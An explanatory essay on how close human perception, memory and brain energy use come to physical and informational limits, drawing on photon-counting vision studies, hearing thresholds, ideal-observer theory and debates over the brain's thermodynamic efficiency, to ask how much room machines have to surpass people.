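# How Close Human Abilities Are to Their Limits, and Where Machines Can Go Further

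## What it means for an ability to be near its limit

Some human abilities are close to the best performance possible, and others are far below it. In a dark room, a person can notice a flash so dim that only a handful of photons, the smallest units of light, register in the eye. No detector could register less than one. The same person cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in their head, but an ordinary computer can do it in a fraction of a second. Physicists and psychologists have measured how far a few abilities, mostly in perception, are from their limits, but for many others nobody has a good figure.

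The distance matters for judging the risks of AI, because a machine can beat people by a wide margin only where people fall far short of what is possible. Suppose the best human negotiators already win nearly every concession the other side would make. An AI negotiator could then do only slightly better, however much computing power it had. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this kind of reasoning to argue that AI systems will be far easier to control if they are not much more capable than people who work with AI assistance.

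The *ceiling* of a task is the best performance possible under stated conditions, such as the input, energy or time allowed. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and the ceiling. The ceiling depends on the conditions. For example, a blurred photograph of a number plate limits how accurately the plate can be read, and adding a second photograph from another angle raises that limit. A task can have plenty of headroom even if no machine yet outperforms the best human.

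### Five sources of a ceiling

A ceiling can come from any of these:

- Physical law. The physicist Bialek (2002), in *Thinking about the brain*, gives the plainest case: light comes in whole photons, and nobody can count half of one.
- The information in the input. If rain has worn the date off a gravestone, no expert can read it from the stone.
- A *design limit*, which is a ceiling for machinery of one kind that other machinery need not share. A nerve cell can fire only so many times a second, and a transistor switches far faster.
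- Perfect performance at a closed task, meaning one with fixed rules and a known best result. A careful ten-year-old can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, and against a perfect opponent no machine will ever do better than that.
- The resistance of an opponent or target. Against someone who picks at random in rock-paper-scissors, every strategy wins as often as it loses in the long run.

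Physical law limits people and machines alike. The information in the input sets the same limit for both only if they receive the same input, and a machine may have better sensors or more records. A design limit applies to only one kind of machinery, which makes it a promising place for another kind to do better.

More than one thing can limit performance on the same task. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the example of professional sport. Few people would watch a sport with a predictable winner, so leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep the teams evenly matched. Even an excellent forecaster will therefore often be wrong about the games.

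### The ideal observer

For some tasks, researchers can calculate the limit on performance exactly. They do this using an *ideal observer*, a theoretical performer that makes the best possible use of the information in a given input. Kersten and Mamassian explain in *Ideal Observer Theory* (2009) that what counts as "best" depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. For example, if missing a fire is much worse than raising a false alarm, the ideal smoke detector goes off on weak evidence.

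A small example shows how the calculation goes. Take two coins that look alike, one of which lands heads 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Somebody picks one of them at random, tosses it ten times and asks an observer which coin it was. If right answers are all that count, the best rule is to name the 60 percent coin when heads outnumber tails, name the other when tails outnumber heads, and guess when the count is five all. To find how often this rule succeeds, suppose the coin was the 60 percent one, and add the chances of six, seven, eight, nine and ten heads, plus half the chance of five:

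0.251 + 0.215 + 0.121 + 0.040 + 0.006 + ½ × 0.201 ≈ 0.733

By symmetry, the figure is the same for the other coin. So the ceiling is 73.3 percent, and no person or machine that sees only those ten tosses can beat it in the long run. The other 26.7 percent is *irreducible error*, the error that even the best possible predictor makes with the information available. With more information the ceiling rises, reaching about 98 percent for a hundred tosses.

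The ideal observer makes errors because of *noise*, random variation that hides or distorts a signal. Here the signal is the coin's bias, and the noise is the luck of the tosses. About one time in nine, the 60 percent coin gives exactly four heads in ten tosses and looks like the other coin. Information is measured in *bits*. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely things is true. Picking out one of eight equally likely things takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers suffice. Learning which coin was tossed is therefore worth one bit, but ten tosses supply, on average, only about a quarter of a bit.

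Now suppose that a person attends to only five of the ten tosses and applies the same rule to those. They will be right 68.3 percent of the time. That looks close to the ceiling, only five points short, although this person has thrown away half of the evidence. Psychologists therefore prefer a measure called statistical efficiency, which Tokita, Ueda and Ishiguchi (2016), in *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics*, define as

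F = (d′ of the human ÷ d′ of the ideal observer)²

The quantity d′, pronounced "d-prime", measures how well an observer can tell two possibilities apart, in units of the noise, and it is zero for someone who does no better than chance. The square is there because d′ grows slowly: four times as much independent evidence only doubles it. Squaring the ratio turns it back into a share of the evidence. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, a study of medical images, reads efficiency in the same way, as the fraction of the task-relevant information that an observer uses. For the coins, d′ comes to about 0.95 for the person and 1.25 for the ideal observer, which gives an efficiency of 58 percent. (It comes out a little above one half partly because ten tosses can end in a tie, and this makes them worth no more than nine.)

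Human efficiency on simple perceptual decisions reaches about 50 percent at best, according to Tokita and colleagues. In one task that Bialek describes, people try to detect weak mirror symmetry in random patterns. As the symmetry weakens, it reaches a statistical limit beyond which no observer can tell it from chance, and people come within a factor of two of that limit. Efficiency is low for complex patterns such as faces, objects and letters, as Conrey and Gold (2009) note.

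However, low efficiency does not always mean that people have much room to improve in everyday life. The ideal observer did much better than people in most tests, but *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) gives two reasons why the comparison may overstate its advantage. The ideal observer is given exact information about how the experimenter generated the images, and human vision is adapted to natural scenes rather than laboratory displays. For realistic images, researchers can train a neural network as an approximate ideal observer, but people outperform these networks at many tasks, so the networks cannot be very good approximations. Researchers can also measure networks against an ideal observer, as *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* does for networks that classify objects.

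The method works only for some tasks. *Human efficiency for recognizing 3D objects in luminance noise* (Tjan, Braje and colleagues, 1995) points out that efficiency is measurable only if something limits the ideal observer as well. In that study, the ideal observer had to pick the most likely object from a known collection, given a noisy view of it. Without any such uncertainty it would never err, and comparing people with it would not give a useful ratio. For tasks such as proving theorems or winning over a voter, nobody knows how to specify an ideal observer. The most direct evidence that people could be surpassed at such tasks is a machine that already does better than any person. Its lead gives only a minimum estimate of how far human ability is from the limit, since the machine may itself be far below it.

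### Which human to measure from

Headroom also depends on whose performance counts as human performance. Ordinary people can repeat back about seven digits, give or take two, after hearing them once. *Neural Evidence of Superior Memory* describes an experiment from the late 1970s in which two college students with ordinary memories practised this task for several hundred hours, after which they could recall more than 80 digits. That is a gain of about one *order of magnitude*, or a factor of ten (two orders are a factor of a hundred, three a factor of a thousand). A machine that recalls 40 digits is far above the level of a typical person but far below that of those two students.

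Claims that an AI system has reached "human level" often rest on comparisons with people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale based on the whole world population instead. In its simplest version, each step up the scale means that a tenth as many people can do the task. At least one person in ten can do tasks below level 1, between one in a hundred and one in ten can do tasks between levels 1 and 2, and so on. The scale's main weakness is that it relies on a language model to extrapolate from the groups researchers have tested, because nobody has tested the whole world.

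*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, and reporting the share of them it outperforms. A system at the 99th percentile would match almost anyone in the sample. The paper also considers requiring a system to beat the sample's best score, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. This makes headroom hard to measure, because it is defined relative to the best human, and a larger search usually finds someone better. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, emphasizes that the most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million.

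In practice, testers settle for a few good people. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers, had at least two of them attempt each task, and took the best attempt as the expert baseline. This baseline is demanding because no single researcher necessarily did that well on every task, but it is also lenient because the best of a few attempts probably falls well short of the best anyone in the field could do.

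Tools complicate the choice further. The researchers in *TasteVal* worked with an AI model that wrote their code, but they could not use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and treat people using AI as the proper comparison. This shrinks the headroom almost by definition, since people using a machine can do much of what it can do. The comparison is useful for judging whether people with good tools can keep up with AI, but it is a poor way to judge what an AI system could do against people who lack those tools.

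Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that abilities do not line up on one scale from less to more intelligent, because any way of weighing one task against another is arbitrary. A calculator, for example, outdoes everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. If they are right, headroom has to be assessed separately for each task, and no single number can sum it up.

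### A gap in score and a gap in consequences

Measuring a gap accurately does not show how much it matters. In the coin game, the ideal observer scores five percentage points higher than the person who uses half the tosses. If they play a thousand rounds and the higher total wins a prize, the ideal observer will win it more than 99 times in 100. Alexander argues that in chess, the best people might play at 99 percent of the optimum and machines at 99.9 percent, and the machines could still win every game. Small gaps also matter when rare failures cause the damage. A guard who stops 99 percent of intruders lets through ten in a thousand, while one who stops 99.9 percent lets through one.

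A large gap, on the other hand, can change very little. Noah Smith observed on his economics blog Noahpinion in 2026 that AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years, while employment and daily life went on much as before. This may be partly because the effects take time. But Smith also expects large effects for a reason unrelated to headroom, which is that a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its data centers will hold, while nobody can copy a skilled person. Many copies of a machine that is no better than a good professional could still matter a great deal.

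The main disagreement is over how many important tasks leave much room to improve on human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people already perform close to the level of irreducible error at many real-world tasks, and the AI researcher François Chollet conjectures that intelligence itself has an upper limit. The AI Futures Project accepts that limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the human level.

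## Seeing dim light and hearing faint sound

The best evidence that people can come close to a limit is from the senses, and physicists have studied vision in the dark the longest. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz heard in a lecture the energy of the dimmest flash that people reliably see. According to *Photon Counting in Vision*, a textbook chapter, he calculated that this was about 100 photons at the front of the eye, and asked a physiologist whether most of them might be lost on the way in. If so, the limit on human sight might be counting single photons. Lorentz was nearly right, though a lot depends on the task and on where one counts the photons.

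### Why light arrives in random numbers

A lamp does not send out photons at regular intervals. Its atoms emit light at unpredictable moments, and it is also a matter of chance whether a molecule in the eye absorbs a passing photon. Two flashes from the same lamp at the same setting therefore deliver different numbers of photons. When events happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. If a flash delivers M photons on average, the probability of exactly n photons is

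P(n) = e^(−M) × M^n ÷ n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The chance of no photons at all is e^(−M), which is 37 percent for a flash that averages one. No eye or camera can see those flashes, because there is nothing to see. Brighter flashes vary too, typically by about the square root of M. A flash that averages 100 photons delivers between 90 and 110 about two times in three, so no detector can reliably tell it from one that averages 102.

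### From one photon to a nerve signal

Night vision depends on rods, of which each eye has about 100 million. *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina* (Rieke and Baylor, 1998) describes what happens when a photon reaches a rod. Rhodopsin, the rod's light-sensitive molecule, has about an even chance of absorbing a blue-green photon travelling along the rod, and two-thirds of absorbed photons produce an electrical response. After absorbing a photon, the rhodopsin molecule changes shape and acts as a catalyst. Within a second it activates at least a thousand copies of a second protein, each of which switches on an enzyme. Each enzyme destroys at least 50 molecules of a chemical messenger that keeps channels in the cell's surface open. Several hundred channels close, which stops at least a million ions from flowing into the rod. The drop in current changes how much chemical transmitter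 the rod releases to the next cell.

In the late 1970s, Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau recorded this drop directly. They sucked part of a single toad rod into a tight glass pipette and measured the current while giving the rod one dim flash after another. The responses came in steps that corresponded to zero, one or two photons. *Photon Counting in Vision* calculates that the steps are distinct enough for someone reading the current at a single moment to miscount on fewer than three flashes in a hundred.

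The rods also responded now and then in complete darkness. Heat occasionally makes a rhodopsin molecule change shape as a photon would, producing a signal that looks just like a photon's. Rieke and Baylor estimated about one such false signal every 90 seconds in a mammalian rod. Since a rod holds about 100 million rhodopsin molecules, each molecule produces one only about once in 300 years. *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, a later review, gives a lower rate for primates, one per rod in nearly three minutes. Even at that rate, a whole eye produces about 600,000 false signals a second. This noise is a design limit, because a cooled detector made of other materials need not have it.

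The retina pools signals from thousands of rods, and adding them all up would bury the signal from a single photon in the noise of the rods that caught none. *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues, 2024) describes how the retina avoids this. The first connection after the rods passes on only the larger responses, which removes noise but also the signals from many real photons. The signal then splits between two kinds of output cell. ON cells fire more when the light increases, and OFF cells fire less. Only the path to the ON cells has a second filter, which blocks a signal unless at least two photons arrive together in a pool of about 2,000 rods. People seem to rely on the ON cells to detect very dim flashes.

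### The fewest photons a person can see

In 1942, Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne measured the smallest number of photons that people can see. Oxford University Press' *How Many Quanta Does It Take?*, a textbook essay, explains how they chose every condition so that observers would need as few photons as possible. Observers first sat in the dark for about 40 minutes, because sensitivity keeps rising for the first 30. The flash appeared about 20 degrees to one side of where they were looking, where rods are densest. Its wavelength was 510 nanometres, the blue-green that rhodopsin absorbs best. It lasted a thousandth of a second and was a sixth of a degree wide. The eye adds up photons that arrive in a small patch within about a tenth of a second, so a flash that was longer or larger than this would have needed more photons.

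Observers saw the flash 60 percent of the time when 54 to 148 of its photons reached the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. Reichardt notes in *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly* that losses inside the eye leave at most 5 to 14 photons for the rods to absorb. These fell among some 500 rods, so hardly any rod can have caught two. A rod must therefore be able to respond to a single photon.

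The estimate of the losses was uncertain, so the team also used a method that does not need one. If an observer sees a flash whenever the rods absorb at least six photons, then by the Poisson formula the observer will see a flash that averages three absorbed photons only 8 percent of the time, and a flash four times as bright, which averages twelve, 98 percent of the time. If one photon were enough, the same rise from 8 to 98 percent would take a 44-fold increase in brightness. The team could therefore infer the threshold from how steeply detection rose with brightness, whatever share of the light was lost. For the three experimenters, who served as their own observers, the best fit was five to seven photons.

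A similar Dutch experiment by van der Velden gave a threshold of only two photons. Horace Barlow suggested in 1956 that the two groups of observers had different standards for reporting a flash. Hecht's observers almost never reported a flash that was not there, which required them to ignore weak signals. Van der Velden's observers accepted more false alarms and could therefore report dimmer flashes. Barbara Sakitt tested the idea in 1972 by having people rate every flash from 0 to 6. Their ratings were consistent with a visual system that counts photons, starting from one or two, and sometimes also counts events not caused by light.

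An ordinary lamp cannot be used to test whether people can see a single photon, because flashes that average one photon sometimes contain two or three. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, used a crystal that occasionally splits an ultraviolet photon into a pair. When a camera detected one of the pair, the experimenters knew that the other had set off towards the observer's eye. Three young men heard two sounds 0.8 seconds apart and had to say which one the light had come with. Out of 30,767 trials, 2,420 counted as single-photon trials, and in these the men were right 51.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

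Even an ideal observer would have scored only about 53 percent. The apparatus lost photons, so one reached the eye in only a fifth of the single-photon trials, and an eye turns only about 30 percent of arriving photons into a signal. That left nothing to detect in about 94 percent of these trials. An effect this small is hard to tell from luck, and guessing would match or beat the men's score about once in 18 attempts. The stronger evidence comes from the 242 trials in which the men said they were confident. They got 60 percent right, which guessing would match about once in a thousand attempts.

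Kilpeläinen and colleagues doubt the result. They report that people did no better than chance in a nearly identical experiment with more trials, which they had not yet published. Their account of the retina predicts this failure, since the ON path discards almost every lone photon. In Leiden, van der Reep and Löffler (2025), in *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments*, describe the single-photon claim as challenged and are preparing another test. Their method uses ordinary laser pulses of varying brightness and calculates from people's answers how often they are right with exactly one photon, two photons and so on. Van der Reep, Molenaar and colleagues (2023) tried it in simulation in *Quantum detector tomography applied to the human visual system*. About 5,000 trials should be enough. Löffler, interviewed by Vanderleek (2025) in *One photon in a sea of darkness*,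 did not know how the experiment would turn out. For now, "a few absorbed photons" is a safer statement of the human threshold than "one".

### How much of the light the eye uses

These thresholds count only the photons that rods absorb. People look much less sensitive if one counts all the photons that reach the cornea. *Retinal Processing Near Absolute Threshold* (Field, Sampath and Rieke, 2005) compares two estimates of the share of those photons that people use. Measurements of how the eye scatters and absorbs light suggest that rods absorb 10 to 30 percent of them, yet people in threshold experiments perform as if they used only 3 to 6 percent.

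The difference has two possible explanations. The retina may discard at least half of the absorbed photons to remove noise. The threshold is then below ten photons, the remaining noise is about what heat produces in the rods, and the rest of the visual system adds almost none. Alternatively, the retina may keep the photons. The threshold is then several times higher and there is more noise than the rods can account for, so the later processing must be poor. Field and colleagues show that the same experimental curve fits an efficiency of either 5 or 11 percent, provided that the threshold rises about 4.5-fold and the noise about threefold. Behavioural results alone therefore never proved that only physics limits human sight. The filters that physiologists have since found in the retina make the first explanation more likely.

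A noiseless detector that caught every photon reaching the cornea would detect 60 percent of flashes averaging 0.9 photons. Hecht's observers needed about 90 photons to do as well, so the ideal detector is about 100 times as sensitive. Some of this gap came from the observers' caution. Observers in later experiments, who accepted more false alarms, could detect flashes a third as bright or dimmer. Much of the rest comes from light that never reaches a rhodopsin molecule.

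People do much better at comparing dim flashes than at detecting them. Kilpeläinen and colleagues asked five people which of two dim flashes was brighter and, in other runs, which of two time intervals contained a flash. The people needed a smaller difference in light to tell two flashes apart than to tell a flash from darkness. A simple photon counter would show the opposite pattern, because the number of photons in a flash varies and darkness delivers none. The retina's filters explain the human pattern. The dimmer flash already brings enough photons to get through them, so all the extra photons in the brighter flash make a difference. People came close to the Poisson limit for the photons their rods absorbed when they compared flashes, but fell far short of it when they detected them.

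All of this applies to an eye that has been in the dark for half an hour, looking at blue-green light through a pupil about eight millimetres across and adding up photons for about a tenth of a second. Instruments do better mainly by changing these conditions. A telescope with an eight-metre mirror collects a million times as much light as that pupil, and an hour's exposure adds up photons for 36,000 times as long as the eye does.

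Man-made detectors have also improved on the rod itself. Rieke and Baylor wrote in 1998 that rods equalled or beat such detectors in several ways. A rod registered about a quarter of the photons that reached it, the same share as a photomultiplier tube. The rod produced one false event every 90 seconds, while the tube produced five to ten a second. But the tube's surface was tens of millions of times larger, so the tube produced far fewer false events per unit area. The camera in the experiment by Tinsley and colleagues registered about 95 percent of photons, though it also produced some false counts. *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) describes newer detectors, some made of superconducting wire, that combine low noise with precise timing.

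### Hearing and heat

The faintest sounds people can hear are also close to a physical limit, this one set by heat. The standard threshold of hearing is a pressure change of 20 millionths of a pascal, about a five-billionth of atmospheric pressure. At 1,000 vibrations a second, such a sound moves the air back and forth by less than a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom.

Hair cells in the inner ear detect vibrations with small bundles of stiff fibres. The bundles behave like springs, and molecules in the surrounding fluid constantly knock them about. The typical size of this jitter is √(kT/κ), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and κ is the stiffness of the bundle. A typical stiffness of a thousandth of a newton per metre gives about two nanometres. The faintest audible sound moves structures in the inner ear by an estimated few tenths of a nanometre to a few nanometres.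 *Optimization principles and the physical limits to biological function* (Bialek, 2004) accordingly describes ears as detecting vibrations about as large as Brownian motion, the random movement caused by heat. This evidence is rougher than the photon counts, because estimates of both the stiffness and the movement vary several-fold and many of the measurements come from animals.

The ear can detect a tone even when the tone moves the hair bundle less than heat does, because the jitter from heat is spread over many frequencies and the tone has only one. Each place in the inner ear responds to a narrow band of frequencies, which shuts out most of the jitter, and averaging over a fraction of a second removes more.

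In *Quantum noise and the threshold of hearing* (1985), Bialek and Schweitzer went further and argued that the ear reaches the limit set by the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. At 3,000 vibrations a second and body temperature, the thermal energy of a vibration is about two billion times the smallest energy step that quantum mechanics allows, so an ear that merely received sound could not come near this limit. Bialek and Schweitzer concluded that hair cells must spend energy to counteract this thermal jitter. Ears do amplify sound actively, and many healthy ears give off faint tones of their own, but that does not show that they reach the quantum limit. The comparison with heat has much better support.

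Here too, instruments surpass human senses by working under different conditions. The LIGO observatories, which detect gravitational waves, use heavy suspended mirrors and laser beams to measure movements far smaller than the width of an atomic nucleus.

### How well the brain uses the signal

In at least one animal, the blowfly, the brain loses very little of the information the eyes pick up. Bialek and a colleague recorded from a blowfly neuron that responds to movement and lies four layers of cells behind the light receptors. Within 30 milliseconds, its signals let them work out how far the scene had shifted to within about 0.06 degrees, a twentieth of the spacing between the detectors in the fly's eye. This precision is close to the limit set by the blur of the fly's lenses and the random arrival of photons.

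People can be nearly optimal at combining what they see with what they feel. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002), Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch, or by both. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to give more weight to the more reliable one. If sight is typically off by 3 millimetres and touch by 4, the best combination gives sight 64 percent of the weight and is typically off by 2.4 millimetres. Ernst and Banks measured how reliable each sense was on its own, calculated how well people would do if they combined the two in the best way, and found that people did about that well.

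"Optimal" here means only that people combine the two estimates well, given the errors they make with each sense. Someone with poor eyesight and clumsy fingers could pass the test. An ideal observer that received the same light and the same pressure on the skin might still do much better.

People make errors when they combine many pieces of evidence. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues showed people series of tilted patterns and asked which category each series came from. Most of the error came from weighing up the patterns, rather than from seeing them or choosing an answer. About two-thirds of the weighing error was random imprecision, and the rest came from consistent biases.

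People can't overcome this kind of imprecision by seeing more evidence. If they add as much random error to each new pattern as the pattern itself contains, they get only half the value of the evidence, whether they see four patterns or four hundred. A computer can add up the same evidence with almost no error, so machines can probably improve on people more in tasks that require weighing many weak clues than in tasks that depend on a single glance.

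Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many such failures in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (2018). People require too much or too little evidence before saying yes, trade speed against accuracy badly, misjudge how confident they should be, and sometimes weight their senses wrongly, contrary to what Ernst and Banks found. Rahnev and Denison conclude that researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal and build models that predict what people do across many tasks. That is sensible advice for psychologists, but the question of headroom remains, because it concerns the size of the shortfall more than its cause.

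### Facts hidden in medical images

People sometimes completely miss information that is in front of them. For *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, from about 284,000 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97 percent of the time. It also estimated patients' ages to within about three years on average. Eye specialists had not known that these photographs could reveal a patient's sex.

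The network worked from the same photographs as the specialists, but it had trained on a great many examples labeled with the patient's sex. That makes the comparison a little unfair, because eye doctors already know whether a patient is a man or a woman and have never had a reason to learn to see it in the retina. The result shows that experts can look at one kind of image for their whole careers without noticing information it contains, but it does not show how well people could do with practice.

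*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), by Judy Gichoya and colleagues, describes a more troubling case. Their networks could tell from X-rays and other scans which race patients had reported, often even after the researchers cropped the images or added noise. Radiologists could not do this from the same images, and the researchers could not determine what the networks were using.

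## The energy the brain uses to compute

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that the brain makes up roughly 2 percent of body weight and uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. A single AI chip can draw fifty times as much power as a brain, but the brain still uses far more energy than the minimum physics sets for some kinds of computing. The comparison therefore doesn't support the view, held by some people, that the brain is close to the best computer physics allows, which might leave machines little room to pull far ahead. A machine can also outperform a brain without using energy as sparingly.

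### The least energy that erasing a bit can cost

Imagine a memory that holds one bit. It is a box with a single gas molecule inside and a removable wall across the middle. If the molecule is on the left, the bit is 0, and if it is on the right, the bit is 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule to the left, whichever side it started on. The least heat this can release follows in four steps:

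1. Before the erasure, the molecule could be on either side. Afterwards it can be on only one.
2. Entropy measures how many arrangements a thing could be in. For W equally likely arrangements it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from two arrangements to one lowers the entropy of the box by k ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
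4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q ÷ T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. So Q must be at least kT ln 2.

This minimum is the *Landauer limit*, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who proposed it in 1961. At body temperature, which is 310 kelvin, it comes to

1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit

At that price, a one-milligram grain of sand that falls one millimetre releases enough energy to erase three trillion bits.

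The Landauer limit applies only to computation that destroys information. An ordinary adder takes in 58 and 23, puts out 81 and keeps nothing else. Since 60 and 21 would give the same answer, nobody can work back to the inputs. An adder that also keeps the 58 loses no information, because subtraction recovers the 23, so the limit sets no minimum energy for it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, explains that any computation could in theory run in this reversible way, probably with modest amounts of extra memory and time. The hardware would have to lose almost no energy to friction or electrical resistance, and researchers have built only small prototypes.

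The brain probably erases a lot of information. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out to Carlsmith that the brain has to turn trillions of photons into simple answers, such as which way to dodge a flying rock, and throws away nearly everything else. Brains are also warm and rely on chemicals diffusing, which is irreversible.

### What 20 watts would pay for

If the brain spent its whole 20 watts on erasing bits at the Landauer limit, it could erase 20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21), or about 7 × 10^21, every second. To compare this with what the brain does, one needs a count of its basic events. Brain cells called neurons send each other electrical pulses, known as spikes, across junctions called synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires about once a second, then 10^14 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second, and the energy for each would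 pay for

7 × 10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 7 million erasures, or 7 × 10^21 ÷ 10^14 = 70 million

The brain spends roughly ten million times the Landauer limit on each synaptic event. The factor could be as high as 700 million if neurons fire only once every ten seconds, a rate Carlsmith allows for in his summary for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

A separate calculation for synapses in the primate cortex gives a similar answer. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that each synapse uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, every second. Each molecule releases about 25 kT of energy, enough for 36 erasures, so a synapse uses enough energy for six to ten million erasures a second.

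The factor of ten million means that the brain's materials and design account for far more of its energy use than the Landauer limit does, and a different kind of machine might use less. But it does not show that a brain could run on two millionths of a watt. A synaptic event does more than erase one bit. The synapse multiplies the incoming signal by its own strength, passes the result to a neuron that adds it to others, and sometimes changes its strength, which is one way the brain learns. If all this takes a thousand erasures, the gap shrinks to a factor of ten thousand. Faster erasure also takes more energy, because an erasure gets down to kT ln 2 only if it happens extremely slowly. Housekeeping, such as making proteins, takes perhaps 25 to 40 percent of the brain's energy, which is too little to change the factor much.

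### What nerve signals cost

In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues used recordings from the blowfly's eye to estimate how much energy nerve cells use to transmit information. A synapse used about 10,000 ATP molecules per bit, while the electrical signals within cells used one million to ten million. Carlsmith quotes their conclusion that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum.

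Much of this energy goes into signalling. For each spike, a neuron lets a great many charged atoms flow in through its membrane and then has to pump them back out. One spike in the human cortex uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, including its effects on all the synapses it reaches. Other parts of the cell are far more efficient. Building a protein from genetic instructions uses only about ten times the Landauer limit per step. Evolution can evidently produce very efficient machinery for some jobs, but building a protein doesn't require sending signals quickly across several centimetres of wet tissue.

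In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert estimate that computation in the cortex uses only 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. Even the 0.1 watts is far more than physics requires, since they estimate that a neuron computes 10^8 times less efficiently than the ideal. The split between computation and communication depends on what counts as computing, but it suggests that a brain with the same cells and shorter connections would need much less energy.

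### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limit

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, argues that the Landauer limit is the wrong standard. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022, he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a computer of its size. Each of his argument's three premises raises the minimum energy needed to compute. In 2023 other LessWrong users offered small cash prizes to people who examined his technical claims in depth, and participants in the debate that followed tested all three premises.

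The first premise is that reliable bits take more energy than kT ln 2, the Landauer limit. Heat jostles the parts of a computer, and a bit held in place by very little energy will often flip by accident. Cannell calculates that a switch needs about five times the Landauer limit to keep errors down to one in a hundred, and about 50 times the limit to be as reliable as a computer chip. A user called DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a device needs this energy to hold a bit but does not have to waste it. A ball stays put in a deep hole, and lifting it out takes work, but a well-made lift could recover most of that work when it lowers the ball into the next hole. Only kT ln 2 has to leave as heat. Cannell answered that the brain and every conventional computer do waste the whole amount.

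His second premise concerns multiplication. A synapse multiplies by letting charged particles through, more of them for a stronger connection, and their number varies at random. As with photons, the typical variation is about the square root of the number. A precision of 8 bits means telling 256 levels apart, so the variation must be no more than about one part in 256. That takes 256 × 256, or about 65,000, particles. Cannell uses 100,000. On his assumptions, the energy for one multiplication is about 300,000 times the Landauer limit, and all the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

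This estimate depends heavily on the precision. Removing one bit cuts the number of particles needed by a factor of four, so a 5-bit multiplication needs about a thousand. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse at around 5 bits. He argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the total. He may be right, but the minimum is still uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

DaemonicSigil also objected that a machine need not multiply this way. A digital circuit represents numbers as exact bits, so it does not need many particles to average out the noise. According to Carlsmith, the most efficient digital designs erase about 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers. Even if erasing each bit takes 50 times the Landauer limit, the total is about a twelfth of Cannell's figure. Cannell replied that such estimates leave out the wires inside the multiplier, and he estimates that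 digital circuits start to use less energy than analog ones at around 8 bits.

A sceptic in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* doubted that synapses could be within even a factor of a thousand of the limit, because every step in passing on a spike wastes energy. Each spike that crosses a synapse releases around 10,000 molecules of chemical transmitter, which the cell then has to collect again, and sets thousands of ions flowing that it has to pump back out. Cannell answered that the synapse also stores and updates a value, which takes more precision than the multiplication alone. The sceptic was not persuaded that this required 10,000 molecules. Cannell's argument shows that a synapse built like ours needs many particles, but it doesn't show that every device doing the same job would need them.

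The third premise is that wiring uses most of the energy, which fits what Levy and Calvert found. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile uses energy to pass a bit to the next. For a wire one millimetre long, this gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules). Real chips fall in that range, which Cannell took as strong support for his model.

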